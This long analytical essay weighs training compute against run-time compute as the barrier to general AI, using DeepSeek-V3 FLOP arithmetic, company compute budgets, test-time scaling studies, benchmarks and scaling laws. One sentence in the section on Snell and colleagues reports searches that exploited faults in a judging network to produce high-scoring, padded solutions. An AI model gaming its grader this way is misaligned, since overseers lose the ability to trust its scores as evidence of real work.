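DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful example because its developers published both numbers. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many groups of parameters, with a small component that selects a few groups for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and the rules apply to these active parameters. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in 55 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. That gives

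6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

for training and 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token for running.

DeepSeek's own figures are consistent with the first number. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million chip-hours for the whole text. If the first number is right, each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly a third of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is believable for a well-run training job.

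On a 486, the training would take 35 billion years, about two and a half times the age of the universe. Running the trained model would take almost seven hours per token, so a 20-token sentence would take just under six days.

The 486 is far too slow to run or train the model, but it falls much further short on training. It would have to be 74,000 times faster to produce three tokens a second, and 230 billion times faster to finish the training in 55 days. Home computers reached the first of these speeds long ago. An RTX 4090, the gaming card from Byrnes's estimate, does enough arithmetic at its peak speed for about 1,100 tokens a second, but it would need 1,250 years to train the model.

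The card cannot run DeepSeek-V3 by itself, because the parameters don't fit in its 24 GB of memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 GB, which is 42,000 times the memory of a well-equipped 486 and about 160 times what a 486 can address. They would fill about a thousand compact discs. Processing each token uses only 37 GB of the parameters, but different tokens use different parts. An early CD-ROM drive would take nearly three days to read 37 GB, so the 486 would spend ten times as long fetching parameters as doing arithmetic.

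DeepSeek-V3 partly resembles the kind of program that the 486 view needs, one that uses only a little of its knowledge at a time. It uses about 5.5% of its parameters, or 37 billion, for each token. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, in mathematics, programming and languages other than English. But 37 billion parameters is still 74,000 times as many as a 486 can use per token at the speed of speech.

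### When running catches up with training

A developer trains a model once and can then copy it for almost nothing, but every token it reads or writes takes more computation. After n tokens of use, running has taken 2 × N × n FLOP. This equals the training compute of 6 × N × D when

n = 3 × D.

The number of parameters cancels out, so any model reaches this break-even point after processing three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens.

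Whether this is a lot depends on how many people use the model. If 100,000 people each use 10,000 tokens a day, it takes about 120 years for running the model to use as much computation as training it did. With 100 million people, it takes 44 days. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer reach that point sooner.

A model's running costs may match its training costs before running it has used as much computation as training did. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips do less useful work per second when running a model than when training one. If a chip serving users works at a third of its training speed, running DeepSeek-V3 has cost as much as training it after about 15 trillion tokens.

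Large companies are far beyond the break-even point. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $4 billion worth of computing to run its models between August and December 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to two billion chip-hours. If each chip performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, less than a third of what DeepSeek's chips achieved in training, the total is 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is enough for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size to process about 10¹⁶ tokens, more than 200 times its break-even number. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, and it spread this work over several of them, so the comparison shows only the rough scale of use.

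General AI might need a much larger model, which would move the break-even point. Boaz Barak (*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, 2022) pointed out that larger models need proportionally more text to be worth training. If a model grows by a factor of X, running it takes X times as much computation per token, but training it takes about X² times as much, so a model 100 times the size takes about 10,000 times as much computation to train.

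Barak guessed that a model doing a person's job would have to process between 100,000 and a million tokens an hour. This is at least ten times the rate of speech, because he allowed for unspoken reasoning and for trying each answer several times. With a million such workers on eight-hour days, the computation used to run DeepSeek-V3 would exceed the computation used to train it after six days to eight weeks. For a model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text, this would take between a year and a half and 15 years.

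He also put prices on this:

| Size of model | Training | Running, per hour of one person's work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion parameters | $50 billion | $100 to $1,000 |
| 100 trillion parameters | $5 trillion | $1,000 to $10,000 |

He thought that nobody might ever pay more than $100 billion to train a system, and that one costing $1,000 an hour to run was unlikely to replace many workers. The larger model costs fifty times the first limit to train, but at most ten times the second to run. These figures use 2022 prices for models that use every parameter on every token, and both training and running have become much cheaper since. Whatever the prices, training costs grow with the square of the model's size if the amount of training text grows with the model.

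### How companies divide their compute

The break-even point compares one training run with the use of one model. A company's yearly bill also includes experiments, failed runs and models it never releases.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024:

| Use | Spending |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion |
| Other research and development | about $4.5 billion |
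| Serving users | $1.8 billion |

OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on serving users as on the training runs that produced its released models. But serving users was only about a quarter of the total, because most of the money went on finding out what to train, which is design search in the terms used for the digit recogniser.

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, before the year ended. They listed $3 billion for training and another $1 billion a year for research computing, spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and counted $2 billion. The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, the estimate assumes 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion.

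Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since published their research spending because they were going public. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the companies' models. Final training runs made up 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the reported $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-V3 would mean it spent $25 million to $58 million on research computing.

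A company that follows others should be able to skip some of the search. MiniMax's higher share fits this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. Z.ai's share fits less well. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, though the corrected share should be somewhat higher because Denain and Wu could not remove the research on those models from the total. Three companies are too few to tell how much of the search a newcomer has to repeat.

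Because these figures are in dollars, they probably overstate how much computation the search takes. Chips used for experiments often sit idle while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run, whereas companies try to keep chips busy throughout a final run. The categories also overlap, because research computing includes both small training runs and running existing models to generate text for training new ones.

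### More recent budgets

OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its payments to Microsoft, its main supplier, are the best indication of how it divided the 2025 total. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, reports payments of $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue (the cost of delivering a product to customers).

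Anthropic's filing for its planned sale of shares is a more direct source. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used it to estimate how much of the company's computing went to customers. Epoch AI has an estimate for the whole of 2025 based on press reports.

| Company and period | Spending on computing | Share for serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% |
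| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | $16.6 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $6.8 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 27% |

The share spent on running models rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. The rise at OpenAI may be smaller than it looks, because some of its payments to Microsoft may not have been for computing. OpenAI's full accounts, which also include salaries and other costs, show a smaller change. Based on figures in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and from TechSpot, cost of revenue rose from 25% of combined research and serving costs in 2024 to 28% in 2025.

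OpenAI's figures also omit some of the computing used to serve users. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products and pays for that computing itself. Epoch AI thinks including it could increase OpenAI's computing fleet by up to about 25%. If it also increased the 2024 bill by 25%, the share spent on serving users would be about 41% instead of 26%. Anthropic's figures already include this kind of computing, because Anthropic pays for it when other companies offer its models.

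Anthropic's shares for running compute cover only paying customers. Serving free users may have cost up to another $640 million in the first half of 2026, which would raise the share to 34%. The remaining two-thirds includes staff use of Claude, which is also running compute, but the company does not say how much.

Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3 times. Part of the reason may be a shortage of computing power, since the filing describes customer demand as higher than the available capacity. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that in the following quarter the company secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, at much higher prices than its long-term contracts, and returned to an operating loss. With more capacity, it would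 presumably have served more customers, and running would have taken a larger share.

### The yearly bill and the first copy

If "main barrier" means the largest share of the budget, the answer depends on what counts as learning. Research and training together have taken between half and three-quarters of the computing budget at OpenAI and Anthropic. Final training runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, far less than serving users did. A system that could do most intellectual work would probably be used much more than today's models, so running it would take a larger share of the budget unless companies increased their research at the same rate.

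The main barrier can also mean the resource that would still be missing if the rest were free. In that sense, producing the first copy of a model matters more than the yearly computing total. DeepSeek published the parameters of DeepSeek-V3, so a company can run it on about ten chips with 80 GB of memory each. Without the parameters, the company would have to work out the design, collect the text, and then train the model on 2,048 chips for 55 days. Running the model with a thousandth of the computation would not help the company get a first copy. Cutting the training computation by the same factor would shorten the run to about 80 minutes, but the company would still need the knowledge and data.

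Nobody has a general AI to run on those ten chips. Being able to run one does not let us create one, unless extra computation while a model is running can make up for what it did not learn in training.

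## Whether more computation at run time can replace training

A program that has learned little can sometimes make up for it by computing for longer at run time. A chess program that evaluates positions crudely may beat one that evaluates them better if it looks further ahead. If this worked without limit, nobody would need an expensive training run, and learning would be only one of two ways to use the same computation.

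### The exchange rate in Hex

The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same at any board size, so he could make the game harder in even steps by enlarging the board from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks at different stages of training and rated them by having them play one another. He fixed the top of the rating scale using MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on these boards.

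The networks were trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a program plays against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions. The program plays better with this search than with the network alone. The network then learns to imitate the search, which improves later searches. Each search during training covered 64 positions.

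Jones then took trained networks and varied only how much they searched when playing, from one position to 512. On the largest board, a network with ten times as much training reached the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search. This surprised him. He had expected a given improvement to take much less computation at run time than in training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

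Which of the two is the better buy depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes T and all its games together take R. Ten times the training with a fifteenth of the search saves computation if

10T + R/15 < T + R,

which means R must be more than about 9.6 times T. A program built for one tournament should train less and search more, and a program with millions of users should do the opposite.

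The exchange is much less helpful to someone who hopes to skip training altogether. At the same rate, cutting training by a factor of a million would require about 11 million (15⁶) times as much search. Jones tested only a 512-fold range of search, which corresponds to about a 200-fold range of training, and each network's rating levelled off as its search grew. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports a similar relation between training and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but this finding concerns only training. Board games also suit search unusually well because the program knows exactly what position each move leads to, while someone planning a negotiation doesn't know exactly what each step will lead to.

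### A small language model against a large one

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested a similar exchange with a language model on 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They gave the model extra computation in two ways. In one, it wrote many solutions, and a second network trained to judge each step helped pick the best. In the other, it wrote an answer and repeatedly revised it. Ordinary models were bad at revising, so the team trained theirs to do it. Even after this training, the model changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so the program had to choose among the versions instead of simply using the last one.

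The opponent was a model with about 14 times as many parameters, which answered each question once. By the usual cost rules, it took 14 times as much computation to train and to run. The small model could spend the difference on extra attempts. If both models learn from D tokens and later produce U tokens in use, the computation the small model can afford per answer, as a multiple of its normal amount, is

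14 + 3 × 13 × D/U.

Snell and colleagues compared the models at three levels of use, which work out as follows:

| Tokens produced in use, per token of training | Computation the small model can spend on each answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times the normal amount |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

The small model generally did better than the larger one on all but the hard questions when use was light, but only on the easy questions when use was heavy. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method of using run-time computation helped much, and the larger model was a better use of computation.

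If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success, but when p is 0.01%, they give only 1%. Repeated attempts don't change p, whereas training can raise it.

Run-time search also needs a way to recognise the right answer. Snell and colleagues found that the more intensive searches sometimes exploited faults in the judging network, producing high-scoring solutions padded with repetitive steps.

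The comparison favored the small model in some respects. The totals leave out the computation used to sort the questions by difficulty, which took 2,048 sample answers per question. The larger model was also trained on the same amount of text as the small one, although a developer with more computation would normally increase both the model's size and the amount of text.

Later methods have got much more out of small models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with a billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It also reports that the best method depended on the model, the network that scored its work and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight models and also found that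 no method was always best, though the best result kept improving as more computation was allowed.

This is the most encouraging result so far for small machines, because a 486 could address about a billion parameters. But at 12 minutes a token, the 486 would take four days to generate a 500-token solution and more than a year to generate a hundred, not counting the time to score them. Training the small model also took far more computation than a 486 could provide.

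A developer who knows that a model will make many attempts at each problem should train it differently. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted formulas to 106 small models to find the best use of fixed budgets for training and for running. They found it best to train a much smaller model on far more text than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. The prospect of repeated attempts changed how best to use the training budget, not its size. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters and did simple tasks, so the advice may not carry over exactly to large ones.

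### How reasoning models learn to think for longer

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question, so it can do more work on a hard question by writing more tokens. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. It reads this text as it writes, so it can store partial results there, notice mistakes and try another approach.

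Developers teach this mainly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. Members of OpenAI's mathematical olympiad team told Scientific American that late in their project they had also extended the model's thinking time to hours, with surprising gains. They expected the tasks of a general AI to be harder to mark as right or wrong, which would make this kind of training harder too.

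When a model learns from its own writing, training includes the computation used to run it. Learning from a token takes three times as much computation as writing it, so if the model learns once from everything it writes, writing uses a quarter of the total. If it learns from only one attempt in ten, writing uses 10 units of computation for every 3 used for learning, or more than three-quarters of the total.

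Hex is a more extreme case, because each move in training required 64 evaluations of the network. A program that learned once from each position would spend about 95% of its training computation on running the network to choose moves. Much of the computation that Jones counted as training therefore went into thinking about moves, with the useful results saved in the network's parameters. Snell and colleagues suggested doing the same with language models, by training a model on the results of its own long thinking.

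### Open problems in mathematics

Long thinking should help most where a computer can check the result. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Bloom chose them from 652 open ones, taking only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

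OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable had the same budget and settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different software around the model, Astra brought its total to five:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
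| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the benchmark run, and raised the number of conjectures Astra solved from two to five. Persistence evidently helped, since the other three were solved only with the larger budgets, and the second successful attempt at one of them took four days' work. But Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none.

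These results do not establish how much run-time computation would make up for weaker training, because nobody gave the other four models the larger budget. The additional attempts varied the software as well as the spending, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against reading them as a score. Some failures may also have come from the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean rather than from the mathematics. OpenAI's earlier disproof of another Erdős conjecture was 18 pages long but took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the disproof relied on.

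The price of a success can be very misleading on its own. The cheapest solutions to Astra's five conjectures cost about $1,600 in total, less than 1% of what was spent to get them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of ten other new results at roughly $2,000 in total, but that covers only the problems in the announcement. At least one of the ten did not need Astra. A comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Sol and Fable have since proved the same result in ordinary chat sessions, though by then people knew the problem was worth trying.

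At least some of the unsolved conjectures could be solved. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Without knowing how much computation those proofs took, we can't tell whether they were due to a better model or longer runs.

A smaller test allows a more direct comparison of spending. In October 2026 First Proof (2026) gave several AI systems ten research problems whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages, and expert reviewers marked the results. Astra by itself solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which is based on Astra and calls models many times, solved nine for $1,888, or two more problems for 52 times the spending. A system built on Kimi K3, a weaker model whose parameters anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved none. Ten problems is a small sample, and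 the two expensive systems may have differed in design as well as in their underlying model.

### Puzzle games and the value of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a test that consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its private reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long records.

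ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model was set to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning usually helped a great deal with the standard software, but it hardly mattered when the model's earlier reasoning was preserved, and the better scores cost less. A model that loses its earlier thoughts has to work them out again at the next move. OpenAI had found the same thing with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with a sixth of the output, once the software stopped discarding its reasoning after every move and stopped dropping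 the oldest part of the record.

Total run-time computation is therefore a poor measure of useful thinking. But the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is not evidence that thinking can replace training, because both scores come from the same trained model. Sol's 38.3% with its memory intact suggests that memory alone was not enough, although Sol and Astra were scored on different sets of games. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities partly to major investments in training on text and in reinforcement learning.

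With preserved reasoning, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. Language models need far more text than a child does, but after that training, at least one can learn a new game from less experience than an adult needs. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general AI.

### Learning after release

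A system that does a person's job has to keep learning, because it will meet new colleagues, new procedures and its own mistakes. Astra learned each game by keeping a record and reading it, without any change to its parameters. A small machine could do this with little memory, since the 175,000 characters that the standard ARC software allows would take up about 1% of a 486's 16 MB as plain text. But notes are a poor substitute for practice, and few people could play the violin from written instructions. The model must also reread its notes, or find the relevant ones, each time it needs them.

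The alternative is to keep changing the parameters. Continual learning means training a model on new experience throughout its use. In test-time training, the model trains briefly on material related to its current task and may discard the changes afterwards. In both cases, new training can overwrite old skills. If the post office kept training its digit recogniser only on sevens, it would soon read other digits as sevens too. Mixing in old examples reduces the damage but requires more computation.

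If a 486 had to learn from each token while keeping up with speech, the largest network it could use would shrink from half a million parameters to about 170,000. Training methods that store a correction and two running averages for each parameter would also quadruple the memory the network needs.

For larger machines the extra cost looks modest. A year of nonstop experience, at 95 million tokens, is only one part in 156,000 of the text that DeepSeek-V3 learned from. Training a model of that size on them once takes

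6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 9.5 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

which is about three days of arithmetic for an RTX 4090 at its peak speed, if it had enough memory. Even a hundred passes would take less than a year. Nobody knows whether a hundred passes would teach a model as much as a new employee learns in a year, and repeating the same text has diminishing returns.

Instead of doing this work itself, the small machine could send the day's experience to a data centre and receive new parameters overnight, much as Moravec expected robots to receive what a larger computer had learned at the factory. Thousands of copies could then share the computation needed for each lesson, provided their owners let the experience leave the building.

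## Whether more training compute has produced more general ability

If learning is the main barrier to general AI, systems trained with more compute should be able to do more kinds of work. Researchers have precisely measured how training compute affects a language model's ability to predict text, which is one part of this relationship.

### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in a formula that people now call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a larger model they trained on its lessons. For a model with N parameters that learns from D tokens,

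prediction error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the error that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the error due to the network's limited size, and the third is the error due to the limited amount of text.

These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's error from the colour of its dot. Their fit was

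prediction error = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2,085/D^0.37.

Hoffmann's team had rounded its exponents, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The early stop also made the results look far more certain than they were. Besiroglu calculated that such narrow margins of error would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more exact reading of the chart and reached the same result. It also confirmed the main practical finding, that developers should increase parameters and text at about the same rate.

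The correction affects which shortage looks worse. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion in total. With the unrounded constants, its error divides up like this:

| Constants | Floor | Due to network size | Due to limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Re-estimated | 1.82 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

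The original constants suggest that most of Chinchilla's reducible loss came from too little training text. With the re-estimated constants, too little text and too few parameters contribute about equally, though the constant in the text term is still very uncertain.

If a developer used a hundred times Chinchilla's training compute, with ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the re-estimated formula predicts that the error would fall from 1.974 to 1.886. An infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's text would reach only 1.892, and a network of Chinchilla's size trained on unlimited text would reach only 1.899. To reach 1.886, the developer therefore needs both more learning and a faster machine to run the trained network.

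A 486 would do very badly by this formula. Its 16 MB of memory can hold about 4 million parameters, and a network of that size would have an error of about 4.25 even with unlimited text. The exact number is unreliable because such a network is far smaller than any Hoffmann's team trained.

### Prediction error and ability

Researchers measure prediction error by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging over the whole text. An error of 1.974 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 13.9%. The hundredfold increase in compute would raise this to 15.2%, and a perfect predictor would reach 16.2%.

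The small improvement in the average is a poor guide to what the model can do. Every token counts equally, so a model can improve its score by learning where commas go or what football clubs are called. A small improvement in accuracy per step can also make a large difference in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

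*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes the size of an improvement from its value. Error falls more slowly as compute grows. The first hundredfold increase in compute over Chinchilla reduces error by 0.088, and the next reduces it by 0.039. But the value of the second improvement depends on the task. It would make no difference to a spell checker, while a program that has to finish long tasks might go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

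The formula also covers only training on text. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can change what a model can do without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

### How fast training compute has grown

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power each dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives about the same fivefold growth.

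Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 took about 24 times as much, and Mythos, by outsiders' estimates, nearly 50 times as much. On these figures, the training compute of leading models rose in three years from about 20 times Cotra's lifetime estimate to about 1,000 times.

Growth in training compute may slow soon. Developers have been lengthening training runs by a factor of 1.4 each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. It calculates that runs will reach this length around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

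The models trained with the most compute have often not been the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) noted that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. A chart of record training runs and a chart of record scores therefore partly show different models.

### Test scores and time horizons

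The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models that do not reason at length have improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute, so the training used for reasoning models and the extra computation when they run probably explain much of the difference.

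A single index also doesn't show how much a model's ability varies by subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166 points. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, second overall, scored 167.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task time at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue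 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizon:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |

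METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. One reason is that few of the tasks are that long. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), so the horizons of the best models depend on few results.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could more than double or halve the horizons. Some tenfold increases in horizon are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for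 AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

If compute grows fivefold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon doubles each time compute grows by a factor of about 2.6. But this doesn't show that compute caused the improvement, because training methods, data and the amount of compute that models use at run time also changed over the same years.

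### Comparing models that differ mainly in compute

The fairest test compares models that developers trained in the same way but with different amounts of compute. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 language models within eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used them to estimate how test scores rise with compute, and extended the trend to GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model of early 2025. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as the trend predicted. This supports the view that compute itself produces ability, at least on these tests, but few families of models allow this comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar one and found usable data for only three families, with about five models in each.

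*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a much larger but less tidy sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of the difference in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, release date and developer. It attributes the rest to the individual model.

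A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. Across the whole sample, compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores. Some models used their training compute 41 times as efficiently as others from the same developer and period. For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

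That last figure depends heavily on how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample. OpenAI has not published the amount, and estimates differ by a factor of about 60. GPT-4.5 scored 85%, up from 30% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first year. For each estimate, the effect of compute that Mertens and colleagues found gives the share of this improvement that compute explains.

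| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Training compute | Multiple of Llama 2 70B | Share of improvement explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 80 | 59% |
| tmychow, ten times GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 260 | 75% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 | 115% |

A share above 100% means GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its training compute. Epoch AI's estimate of that compute can't serve as an independent check, because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test scores.

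Mertens and colleagues took their figure from an unofficial website, so they also repeated the analysis without that site's estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model. They list its training compute as about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what it would have needed if it used all its parameters for every token. It actually needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With that figure, compute would explain about a quarter of its improvement over Llama 2 70B instead of about four-fifths. Training compute matters a great deal, but the study does not show that it explains nearly everything at the frontier. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which have made most of the progress since.

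### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, even though Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute.

The explanation is how OpenAI divided the training between pre-training, which teaches a model to predict text, and post-training, which shapes how it uses what it has learned. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. Then they learned to train models to reason, which made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that developers using the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that would have cost $202 million to train, including $2 million for post-training, would cost $22 million.

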